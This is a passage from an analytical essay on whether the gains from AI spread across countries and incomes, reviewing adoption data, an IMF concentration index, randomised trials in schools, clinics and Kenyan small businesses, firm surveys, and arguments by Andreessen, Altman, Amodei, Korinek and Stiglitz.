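| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft wrote that adoption was growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South, which is true in percentage points. Between late 2025 and early 2026, use rose by 2.8 points in the North and 1.3 in the South. Relative to where each started, use grew by 11 per cent in the North and 9 per cent in the South, so the ratio between the two has hardly changed. Its small fall in the second quarter is within rounding error. The logistic curves for two groups showed that a gap that widens in points this early could come from a delay or from lasting exclusion.

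Internet access explains a large part of the gap. According to Microsoft's report, 90.1 per cent of people in the North have internet access, compared with 65.7 per cent in the South. Dividing AI use by internet access suggests that about 31 per cent of internet users in the North use AI, compared with 23 per cent in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and its internet users used AI at the same rate as now, about 21 per cent of its people would use AI, and the gap would shrink from 12.1 percentage points to 6.4. This calculation is rough because the internet figures cover people of all ages and Microsoft uses internet access to estimate AI use.

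Microsoft bases those estimates on anonymous usage data from its own products, adjusted for each country's mix of devices and operating systems. The estimates are probably less reliable where most people go online by phone. They also count anyone who used AI at all during the period, so they measure uptake rather than sustained use.

Differences within each group are larger than the difference between the two averages. In the second quarter, 73.3 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI, compared with 13.4 per cent in Thailand. The United States, where the leading AI companies are based, ranked 21st in the first quarter, at 31.3 per cent. Use had grown fastest since early 2025 in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, by 34 to 43 per cent. Microsoft attributes much of this growth to models that work better in Asian languages. Use in South Korea jumped after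 OpenAI released a model with much better Korean, which fits that explanation, but governments were also promoting AI in the same period.

### Income and the use of Claude

Anthropic publishes data on where people use its AI model, Claude. Its usage index divides a country's share of all Claude use by that country's share of the world's working-age population. Denmark scored 2.1, so its share of Claude use was about twice its share of that population. In its January report, which covers November 2025, Anthropic (2026) found large gaps between countries and no sign that low-use countries were catching up or falling further behind.

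Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the gap in use between countries had widened slightly by February, with the top 20 countries' share, adjusted for population, rising from 45 to 48 per cent. Within the United States, states with little use were still catching up, but more slowly than before. In January, Anthropic had estimated that use per person would be equal across states within two to five years. After three months of new data, it revised the estimate to five to nine years, which shows how unstable such projections are.

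Anthropic concluded that income explains uneven use well. Across 114 countries, GDP per head that is 1 per cent higher goes with about 0.7 per cent more Claude use per person. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, divided the same countries into three equal groups by income and estimated the relationship in each:

| Countries | Extra use for each 1% of extra income |
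|---|---|
| Low income | 0.76% |
| Middle income | 0.44% |
| High income | 0.63% |
| All 114 | 0.69% |

A country with twice the income of another would have about 61 per cent more AI use per person on the overall estimate, and 36 per cent more on the middle-income estimate. Strauss therefore argues that countries such as Brazil and Malaysia could increase AI use through education, infrastructure and language skills, without waiting to get richer.

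Strauss's figures show that income matters less among middle-income countries, not that it doesn't matter. The flatter slope also doesn't show on its own whether these countries use more AI than their income predicts. Strauss stresses how many people live in middle-income countries, but his middle group leaves out the most populous ones, because India and Indonesia fall into his low-income group and Anthropic has no data for China. His stronger objection is that a link between income and use cannot show whether AI will make living standards diverge, because that depends on what AI does for the people who use it.

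Work is the most common use of Claude overall, but coursework makes up a larger share of use in the poorest countries than elsewhere, and personal use makes up a larger share in the richest. Anthropic suggests that the first users in any country tend to have a specific, demanding purpose and that casual users come later.

Early users may also get more out of each conversation. In the March report, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, and about 3 points more likely when Anthropic compared people doing the same task. If people learn by using AI, late starters will be at a disadvantage for a while. But the comparison leaves out everyone who signed up, did badly and quit. Also, Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded.

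### The IMF's concentration index

Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), used Anthropic's data to ask whether AI saves time mainly in well-paid occupations. Anthropic matches each conversation to a work task, such as correcting software, and each task belongs to an occupation. Claude estimates how long the task would take with and without AI. Fan and Nguyen then calculate:

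index = (2 / μ) × Σ g × (R − ½) × e

For each occupation, g is its share of all the hours saved, e is its share of workers, and R is its position on the country's wage ladder, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Σ means the sum over all occupations, and μ is the sum of g × e. The index is positive if well-paid occupations get more than their share of the saved hours, and its maximum is 1. If a country has three occupations of equal size, and the lowest-paid gets 10 per cent of the saved hours, the middle one 20 per cent and the best-paid 70 per cent, the index is 0.4.

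In February 2026 the index was 0.49 in the United States, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania. Fan and Nguyen conclude that in most low-income countries the gains go almost entirely to a small professional class.

But the index depends heavily on how large that class is. In the United States, professionals make up 23 per cent of workers and get 84 per cent of the saved hours. If they got all the saved hours, the index would be only 0.53. In a country where the best-paid group made up 2 per cent of workers and got all the saved hours, it would be 0.98. So the difference between the American and Tanzanian figures mostly reflects how few Tanzanians have professional jobs, not how far AI has spread to other occupations in the United States.

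The formula also gives large occupations extra weight, because g already reflects how many people work in each one. The standard version of the index, which economists use to study inequality in health, avoids this and gives about 0.44 for the United States.

The concentration index fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 over the next three months. Fan and Nguyen found that it fell slightly faster where English is an official language, perhaps because models were trained on more of those countries' laws, textbooks and business documents.

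Some of the fall may come from how Anthropic reports its data. To protect privacy, the company withholds a task from a country's figures if too few conversations there involved it. Mainly for this reason, 29 per cent of conversations in the country data have no task attached. A country with few users loses more of its rarer tasks, which can make its use look narrower than it is. As use grows, more tasks appear in the figures, and the index can fall even if people use AI for the same things as before. Fan and Nguyen also warn that, because Claude has attracted many software engineers, a falling index may partly reflect Anthropic gaining a wider range of customers.

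The data also do not include users' jobs. If a shopkeeper asks Claude to write an advertisement, the conversation counts as marketing, so the index may undercount use by people in lower-paid work.

### The 2.7-trillion-dollar estimate

Fan and Nguyen also estimate that the time AI saves is worth 2.7 trillion dollars a year across 86 countries, or 3.4 per cent of their combined GDP. They multiplied the number of conversations by the hours saved in each and by local wages. For example, Claude estimated that modifying existing software takes 3.54 hours without AI and 18 minutes with it. At the average American wage for computing and mathematical work, the 3.24 hours saved are worth about 165 dollars.

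Nobody outside the AI companies knows the total number of conversations. Fan and Nguyen estimated 800 million a week on all services. They used outside estimates of Claude's web traffic, which suggested about 200 million conversations a week, and assumed that Claude had a quarter of the market. Other plausible assumptions produce totals from 1.6 trillion to 6.1 trillion dollars.

The result implies that an average conversation saves roughly 65 dollars' worth of labour, which is probably too high. In Anthropic's data for the same week in February 2026, 42 per cent of conversations were personal and 12 per cent were coursework, so fewer than half were for work. Yet the method matches 93 per cent of conversations to a work task and values the time at a wage. Help with homework, for example, is valued at what people who work in education earn. However, Fan and Nguyen left out businesses that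 connect Claude directly to their own software, and including them would raise the total.

They do not present the figure as an increase in GDP, because a worker who finishes early may not produce anything more. The figure also excludes what people and firms pay for AI. If people start quoting it without these caveats, it could end up like McKinsey's 3.7 trillion dollar figure for digital finance.

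High-income countries account for 96 per cent of the total. The saved time is worth 4.2 per cent of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6 per cent in middle-income countries and 0.1 per cent in low-income ones. Most of the errors in the method affect every country, so the pattern across income groups is more reliable than the total.

### Trials in schools

Usage data cannot show whether students who ask an AI for help learn more than those who don't. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), a World Bank working paper, Martín De Simone and colleagues tested this with a randomised trial in Benin City, Nigeria. First-year senior secondary students practised English with Microsoft Copilot in after-school sessions for six weeks in 2024, with guidance from teachers. Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time.

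Students with a place in the programme scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those without one. The difference was 0.31 on a wider test that also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI. De Simone and colleagues equated the gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, a figure that is high partly because students there learn little in an ordinary year. Girls gained more than boys, and students who started with better marks gained more than weaker students.

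Students in this trial gained about as much in English as students at the Mindspark centres in Delhi gained in Hindi, and in a third of the time. As in Delhi, the students also got extra hours and adult attention, so the trial does not separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the lessons around it. Six weeks is also too short to show whether students would keep coming once the novelty wore off.

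A trial in Turkey shows how AI can reduce learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 high-school students one of three kinds of help with math practice problems. One group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a version with instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers, and the third had only their books and notes.

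| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with books only | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the answer. Practice scores alone would have made both versions look like a great success. The hints prevented the harm, but students who got them still learned no more than those with books.

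Two other trials put a human tutor between the AI and the student. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), by Rose Wang and colleagues, gave half of about 900 American tutors an AI that suggested what to say next. Students whose tutors had the AI were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for students of the lowest-rated tutors. In a 2025 trial by Google and the education company Eedi, human tutors checked each message that Google's LearnLM model drafted for students in five British secondary schools. Students who received these messages solved 66 per cent of problems on the next topic, compared with 61 per cent for those whose tutors wrote the messages themselves. That trial had only 165 students, and the companies that make the product ran it.

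The best results so far come from programmes in which teachers or tutors directed how students used the AI, but no trial in ordinary schools has compared the same tool with and without that support.

### Trials in clinics

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, see most patients. Penda and OpenAI tested a tool called AI Consult, which reads the notes as a clinician types them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means the clinician should stop and read the advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Robert Korom and colleagues, covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not.

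Independent doctors then reviewed the notes from 5,666 of the visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer errors in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. Some of this fall may come from better notes, since the reviewers could judge only what clinicians had written down. The effect on patients is less clear. When Penda followed up, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so detecting a benefit would take a very large trial.

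AI Consult needed complements too. At first, clinicians often left red signals unresolved. Penda then coached them, appointed colleagues to promote the tool and tracked how each clinician responded. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red signal fell from more than a third to about a fifth.

The largest clinical trial of AI so far is MASAI, which Kristina Lång and colleagues ran in Sweden with about 106,000 women who came for breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every scan. In the AI group, software sorted the scans by risk, and only the riskiest went to two radiologists. Screening in this group found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent less reading work. By 2026 the team had also counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often the dangerous ones that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the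 group without AI. This is good evidence that AI did not make screening worse, but the difference is too small to show that it made screening better.

Other results are weaker or negative. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 American doctors to use one of two AI tools that write up consultations from recordings, or to use neither. One tool cut the time doctors spent on each note by about 10 per cent compared with the control group, while the other made no significant difference. Doctors who were given a tool used it in only about three visits out of ten.

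A study of colonoscopy in Poland suggests that clinicians may also lose skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after four centres introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel, doctors working without it found at least one precancerous growth in 22 per cent of colonoscopies, down from 28 per cent before. The study was not randomised, and doctors may have had different patients or more work in the later period.

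### A high score on simulated cases

These effects look modest compared with what AI can do in simulations. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science* and summarised the study in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through the same simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis.

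| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could use reference materials. In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), physicians worked without them and got only 20 per cent of the journal cases right.

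The study is strong evidence of capability, and the result on emergency cases shows that the system's advantage extends beyond rare diseases. The study does not measure a net effect, because no patient's treatment changed. In a clinic, someone has to give the system accurate information, order the tests it recommends and act on its answer. Many patients also have minor illnesses that any clinician would recognise, so there is less room for improvement than in cases that physicians usually get wrong.

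An AI working alone can do much better than people using it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, but GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group. Many physicians apparently treated it as a search engine or stayed with their first opinion.

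In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of a medical problem and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the researchers entered the full description, language models named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would at home. Some left out important symptoms, and others overlooked a correct suggestion in the model's reply.

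Both trials used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, which would recover some of the loss, but higher scores on complete case descriptions do not show that they are.

### Business advice in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues report a trial of whether AI can raise the incomes of small business owners. They randomly gave 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs either a GPT-4-based adviser they could message on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. After five months, the two groups had similar revenues and profits on average.

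That average combined opposite effects. In the 2025 revision of the study, entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing better than most before the trial gained about 15 per cent from the AI adviser, and those who had been doing worse lost about 8 per cent. An earlier version put the gain at just over 20 per cent and the loss at about 10 per cent.

Otis and colleagues also changed their explanation. They first thought that the weaker entrepreneurs had asked for help with harder problems. In the revision, they found that both groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Weaker entrepreneurs were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which can lose money for a business with thin margins. Stronger ones chose advice that suited their business.

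This roughly fits Kentaro Toyama's amplification argument. But *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a large study of customer service in the United States by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, found the reverse. An AI assistant raised agents' productivity by 15 per cent on average, and less experienced and less skilled agents gained most. The assistant suggested replies to routine questions, drawing on what the best agents had written. Kenyan shopkeepers, by contrast, had to decide which of several plausible suggestions to try, with no expert's example to copy. AI may therefore narrow gaps in performance where it passes on good answers and widen them where users have to judge the answers themselves. Confirming this would require trials that vary the kind of task.

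### What firms report

Surveys of firms cover far more people than these trials but measure effects less precisely. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of their firms used AI. Yet more than 80 per cent of firms reported no effect from AI on their employment or productivity over the previous three years.

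Light use probably explains part of this. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter did not use it at all. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, although use is growing fast. They found small effects on jobs and productivity so far, and think the recent rise in American productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI.

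An executive would also find it hard to notice an effect of 1 or 2 per cent, because sales and staffing change by more than that for other reasons. The answers therefore rule out large effects in most firms, but not small ones. Fan and Nguyen point out that surveys like this cannot show which tasks AI performs or whose time it saves.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, accountants and software developers, to official data on pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots said they saved about 3 per cent of their working time. But chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and the estimates ruled out an average effect larger than 1 per cent. The data end in 2024, before AI could complete long tasks on its own.

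A large effect should appear first in software. Developers worldwide uploaded code changes to the website GitHub 78 per cent more often in early 2026 than a year earlier, according to Microsoft, which owns the site. Employment of software developers in the United States rose by 8.5 per cent in 2025 to a record 2.2 million, and in March 2026 it was still about 4 per cent higher than a year before. Companies may have ordered more software because it became cheaper, as Microsoft suggests, but the number of uploads does not show how much the extra code is worth.

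The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect more from AI over the next three years. On average, they forecast that it will raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. Employees, whom the team surveyed separately, expect AI to increase employment by 0.5 per cent.

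## Would aligned AI spread its gains by default?

Marc Andreessen has made the best-known case that AI will benefit nearly everyone without special policies. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay for his venture capital firm a16z, he argued that the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to as many people as possible, and that the largest possible market is the world's 8 billion people. Companies in a free market would therefore compete to cut prices until everyone could afford AI, and customers would "capture most of the generated value". The free market was his one condition. His argument did not depend on alignment, a term he associated with attempts to censor AI.

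Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has sometimes come close to this view. In *Three Observations*, an essay from early 2025, he wrote that "increasing equality does not seem technologically determined" and that the balance of power between capital and labour might need early intervention. But he also saw "a lot of ways" in which driving down the cost of AI would be enough. A few months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he listed solving alignment and making AI cheap and widely available as two separate steps.

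OpenAI's 2026 statements are more conditional. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) says that widespread flourishing is "not guaranteed" and that governments may need new economic models for everyone to share in it. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) sets the goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", an AI roughly as capable as a person at most intellectual work, but says this future "will not happen automatically".

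Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects the strong claim. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he was less confident that AI could reduce inequality than that it could invent new technologies. He called growth of 20 per cent a year in poorer countries "a dream scenario, not what happens by default". *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) lists economic disruption among the dangers that would remain even if AI posed no security threat.

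Amodei's dream scenario was growth of 20 per cent a year, which he thought would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of about 2,000 dollars per head, that rate gives roughly 5,000 dollars after five years and 12,400 after ten. China's figure is about 13,000, so even at that rate catching up would take slightly more than ten years, and population growth would lengthen that. Anyone who repeats the 20 per cent without saying it was a dream scenario will present a goal as a forecast, as campaigners did with McKinsey's 3.7 trillion dollars.

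### Five premises

The argument from alignment to broad benefit needs five premises:

1. Aligned AI does what its developers and users ask of it.
2. It is cheap to copy and run.
3. Competition passes the savings on to buyers.
4. People can use AI, or the things it makes better or cheaper.
5. Their incomes hold up.

Alignment supplies the first. It also helps with the fourth, because people are more likely to keep using a system that doesn't deceive them. A badly misaligned AI could do enough harm to cancel any gains, so alignment may well be necessary for broad benefit. But an aligned AI will help a company replace its staff, or a landlord find the highest rent tenants will pay, if that is what its user wants and the rules allow it.

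In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman uses a broader definition, under which aligned AI acts towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". If most people want the gains shared, such an AI would try to share them, so the claim that aligned AI spreads its gains becomes almost true by definition. But the AI would also have to turn down some paying customers, such as a company that wants to keep rivals out of its market, and someone would have to decide what people collectively want. Engineers can test whether a system follows instructions, but they have no agreed test for this broader kind of alignment. Under the narrower definition, the other four premises have to hold for reasons other than alignment.

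### Falling prices and wide markets

There is good evidence that AI gets cheaper quickly, although some of the published figures are loose. In *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. As evidence, he cited a fall of about 150-fold in the price per token, a short piece of text, between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. But OpenAI's list price for a million input tokens fell sixfold between those two models, from 30 dollars to 5. A fall of around 150-fold fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that cost 15 cents.

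Altman said in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys enough electricity for almost 20,000 queries. An AI agent that works for hours uses far more electricity than a single query.

If prices keep falling tenfold a year, a job that costs $1,000 on today's best system will cost $10 in two years. Someone who can spend only $10 will therefore stay about two years behind. This delay hardly matters to a pupil learning fractions, but it may matter a great deal to a small exporter whose competitors use the best systems, because the exporter's sales also depend on what those competitors can do.

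Sellers may also earn more by leaving people out. Suppose that 100 customers would each pay 200 dollars a year for a service, that 900 others would pay 10 dollars, and that serving them costs nothing. The seller earns 20,000 dollars a year if it charges 200 dollars and serves only the first group, but 10,000 if it charges 10 dollars and serves all 1,000 people. It will reach everyone only if it can charge the two groups differently, for instance by offering a limited free version.

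AI companies do offer free versions, which makes AI a better example for Andreessen's argument than the one he chose, Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and moved on to cheaper models. By the end of 2025, Tesla had sold about 9 million cars, roughly one for every 900 people in the world. Mobile phones, which he also mentioned, come much closer to "everyone gets the thing".

### Profits in 2026

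Recent company results suggest that competition is strong among AI model developers and much weaker among AI chip makers. In the quarter that ended in late October 2026, NVIDIA, the leading chip designer, made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, a margin of about 56%. The direct cost of what it sold was only a quarter of its revenue.

Anthropic's revenue grew to 17 billion dollars in the third quarter, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company had returned to an operating loss. The net loss of 23.3 billion dollars is weak evidence about prices. An accounting adjustment explains 94 billion of the 104 billion dollars that Anthropic lost over nine months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

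Anthropic's customers therefore paid less in that quarter than the company spent on computing, research and staff, as Andreessen's argument predicts. This may not last. Anthropic had made an operating profit the quarter before, and investors cover losses because they expect larger profits later. AP also reports that the company has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic will need many more customers, higher prices or both.

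NVIDIA is in much the same position as the inventor in the lamp market whose rivals could not yet use the new machine. Its profit margin gives others a strong reason to compete, and Google and Amazon already design their own chips. Until rivals catch up, much of what users and investors pay for AI will go to NVIDIA, however hard the model developers compete with each other.

NVIDIA would earn about 260 billion dollars a year at its October rate. If that were 2.2 per cent of the value of AI, the share that Nordhaus estimated innovators capture, AI would be worth almost 12 trillion dollars a year. Fan and Nguyen estimate that the time AI saves is worth 2.7 trillion, which is probably too high. The comparison is rough, because chips bought today will go on producing value for years and the time people save is only part of that value.

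In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz doubt that competition will sustain itself. They argue that information technologies tend towards natural monopoly, in which one large supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several small ones. They expect a few "superstar firms" in a few powerful countries to serve the whole world. Competition authorities in those countries would have little reason to protect customers elsewhere.

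### Whether AI can supply what users lack

The best reason to expect AI to differ from earlier technologies is that it can provide some of its own complements. Earlier technologies needed complements that did not come with them, such as teachers for laptops and machines for electricity. AI can explain a lesson, advise a nurse or show a shopkeeper how to use it, in the user's own language. As AI agents take over whole tasks, users also need less skill to get a result.

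AI companies also fix faults quickly. Amodei recalls that early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and that many people took this for a permanent limitation. Developers now collect examples of what a model does badly and train the next one on them, often within a few months. One Laptop per Child had no comparable process, and its laptops stayed much the same while schools waited for repairs.

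People can gain from AI without using it. Amodei points out that malaria is hard to eradicate partly because patients need treatment every time they catch it, whereas a one-dose vaccine would be much simpler to distribute. Such a vaccine would still depend on access and uptake, but not on sustained use. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of powerful AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, given a huge effort in public health and philanthropy.

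Other complements are physical, and better advice does not produce them. Suppose a rural clinic diagnoses half of its malaria patients correctly and has the right drug in stock 60 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of those it treats finish the course. It cures about 21 per cent of its patients. If an AI adviser raised correct diagnoses to 95 per cent, the clinic would cure about 40 per cent. If the AI's reminders also persuaded 85 per cent to finish the course, it would cure about 48 per cent, more than double the original rate, at little cost. But without more drugs, no improvement in diagnosis or reminders could raise the cure rate above 60 per cent.

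Many people also lack electricity. In sub-Saharan Africa, around 600 million had none in the early 2020s. AI may help engineers plan grids and design cheaper batteries, but a government or company still has to buy and install the equipment.

Institutions can fail in ways that good advice will not correct. Amodei imagines "AI finance ministers and central bankers" matching the growth of about 10 per cent a year that several East Asian economies achieved in the late twentieth century. He also warns that corruption and weak institutions would get in the way. A minister who keeps a wasteful subsidy because it pays his supporters already knows that it is wasteful, so better advice will not change his decision.

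People may also refuse help that would work. Amodei worries that those least able to judge a technology will reject it, fall further behind and become even less likely to accept it. He expects this to fade, since most people eventually adopt consumer and health technologies when they can choose for themselves. That is a reasonable account of how mobile phones spread, but alignment will not make people trust AI unless they can tell an aligned system from a misaligned one.

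### Slow diffusion and the reply that it buys time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build on them, and people's adoption of those products. Adoption can happen only as fast as organisations, laws and habits change, as was the case with the electric motor. They expect it to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

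One of their examples is a tool made by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its input data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly recognising cases that doctors had already found. Hospitals have good reason to be slow to adopt such tools, because a high score in the developer's tests does not show that a tool is safe.

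Amodei agrees that slow diffusion is real but thinks it will "merely buy us time". He reports that companies are taking up AI much faster than any earlier technology, and he expects start-ups to help hesitant companies adopt it or to take their customers. This is a serious answer to the argument from electric motors, because a start-up built around AI has no old factory to scrap. The answer is weaker for hospitals, schools and courts, which new companies cannot easily replace.

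Rapid progress in AI capabilities does not settle the dispute, because Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how AI is used. Surveys in 2026 still found that most firms used AI only lightly. Better evidence would be how many firms have reorganised their work around AI, and how much more they produce than similar firms that have not.

Amodei was writing about job losses, where a delay gives people time to prepare, but a delay in better medicine or teaching hurts those who wait. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, forecasts of quick and broad benefit will overestimate the speed. If Amodei is right, the gains will come sooner, which removes one objection to the claim that aligned AI would spread its gains by default. But the threat to wages will also come sooner, and he fears that start-ups could concentrate the world's wealth in Silicon Valley.

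### Whether wages hold up

Andreessen accuses people who fear job losses of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. In his account, machines lower prices, shoppers spend the savings on other things, and new industries hire the people who lost their jobs. He adds that workers who produce more will earn more, because employers compete for them.

Amodei accepts that the amount of work is not fixed, but he expects AI to differ from earlier machines because it could do both the old jobs and the new ones. Farm workers displaced by machinery could move to factories, but AI that replaces an office worker in finance may also do the similar junior jobs in law and consulting. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which researchers will be able to check by 2030.

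Economists often argue that comparative advantage protects people. Even if AI is better at everything, it pays to leave people the tasks at which they are least far behind. Amodei responds that this guarantees people something to do but not a decent wage. If AI is thousands of times more productive, dealing with a human worker may cost more than the work is worth.

Andreessen has since taken a different position on pay. Landymore, in *Top AI Investor Says Goal Is to Crash Human Wages*, reports that he described a crash in wages as a step towards abundance. That fits Andreessen's 2023 essay only if prices fall further than wages. In that essay, he argued that the prices of existing goods would drop to "virtually zero" if machines replaced all human labour.

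Some prices would not fall. In *Three Observations*, Altman expected many goods to become much cheaper but thought that land and luxury goods might become much more expensive. Suppose a household earns 100 dollars a day and spends 40 on rent and 60 on everything else. Its wages fall by half, and all prices except rent fall by 90 per cent. If the rent stays the same, the household has 10 dollars left after paying it, which buys what used to cost 100, so it is better off. If the rent rises by a tenth, to 44 dollars, the household has 6 dollars left and can buy only what it could before. If the rent rises by a quarter, to 50 dollars, it has nothing left for food. People who own their homes, or shares in AI companies, would do much better than tenants who live on wages.

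### Why poor countries could lose

Korinek and Stiglitz, like Acemoglu and Johnson, argue that better technology need not raise wages. If it leads employers to want less labour at the old wage, wages fall, even though the economy produces enough to make everyone better off.

Korinek and Stiglitz also find that an unambiguous improvement in technology leaves workers better off in the long run if high profits lead investors to build more machines until the return on capital is back at its old level. This resembles Allen's account of the industrial revolution, in which British wages caught up after about sixty years. But Korinek and Stiglitz show that the return may not go back to its old level, in which case wages can stay down.

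Within one country, a government can tax the winners and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz are more worried about losses between countries. Many poor countries earn their living by exporting raw materials or goods that need a lot of cheap labour, and AI could reduce the need for both. The authors illustrate this with a simple model in which rich countries combine skilled labour (L) with imported natural resources (N):

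Y = L^γ × N^(1 − γ)

Here Y is world output, and the resource exporters receive the share 1 − γ. Suppose output is 100 and their share is 30 per cent, so they get 30. A new technology then cuts their share to 20 per cent and raises output to 120. They now get 24, a fifth less than before, even though world output has risen by a fifth. Output would have to rise by half, to 150, for them to break even.

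Such a model shows that a loss is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Korinek and Stiglitz write that there is "vast uncertainty" about AI's effects and think China may be among the winners. They also expected digital technology to reduce the demand for energy and natural resources on balance. That expectation looks less certain for some exporters now that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which need copper and a lot of power.

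The threat to labour may be more serious. Several East Asian countries grew rich by selling goods made by low-paid workers, then moving on to more complex products. If robots and AI can make those goods more cheaply in rich countries, the next group of countries may never be able to do the same. That depends on robots as well as software. A country where workers earn 2,000 dollars a year may keep its garment factories for a long time, because a machine that replaces one worker would have to cost less than that per year.

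### Wider gaps and absolute losses

AI could make the world much more unequal and still leave nearly everyone better off. Suppose that income per head is 75,000 dollars in a rich country and 2,000 in a poor one, and that both would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI. In the rich country AI raises growth to 7 per cent at once. The table follows the poor country under different assumptions:

| What happens | Poor country after 10 years | After 20 years | Rich country's income as a multiple, after 20 years |
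|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in either country | $2,438 | $2,972 | 37.5 |
| Poor country gets the same boost at once | $3,934 | $7,739 | 37.5 |
| Poor country gets the same boost ten years late | $2,438 | $4,796 | 60.5 |
| Poor country loses its exports, and its growth stops | $2,000 | $2,000 | 145 |

With a ten-year delay, the gap between the countries widens by more than half and never closes. Yet people in the poor country end up with 61 per cent more than they would have had without AI. The default-benefit claim could still be true, because it requires only that most people in both groups gain.

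If growth stops, the claim is false for the poor country. Its people are a third poorer than they would have been without AI, and that difference is AI's net effect on them. A survey comparing their incomes over time would not show this loss, because they are no poorer than before.

The delay also lowers the late adopter's income even when everybody gains. After 20 years that income is 38 per cent lower than it would have been with no delay, and the gap stays at 38 per cent as long as income grows at the same rate in both cases. This is the main argument for helping poor countries to catch up quickly. The calculation assumes that they eventually get the full boost, but Comin and Mestieri found that countries outside the West have tended to use new technologies less intensively even after adopting them, so the real shortfall could be larger.

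Wider gaps can also leave the poor worse off in absolute terms. If rich countries bid up the price of food, fuel or fertiliser, poorer buyers may be able to afford less than before. Cheap imports and new medicines would have the opposite effect, and income figures don't capture all of their value.

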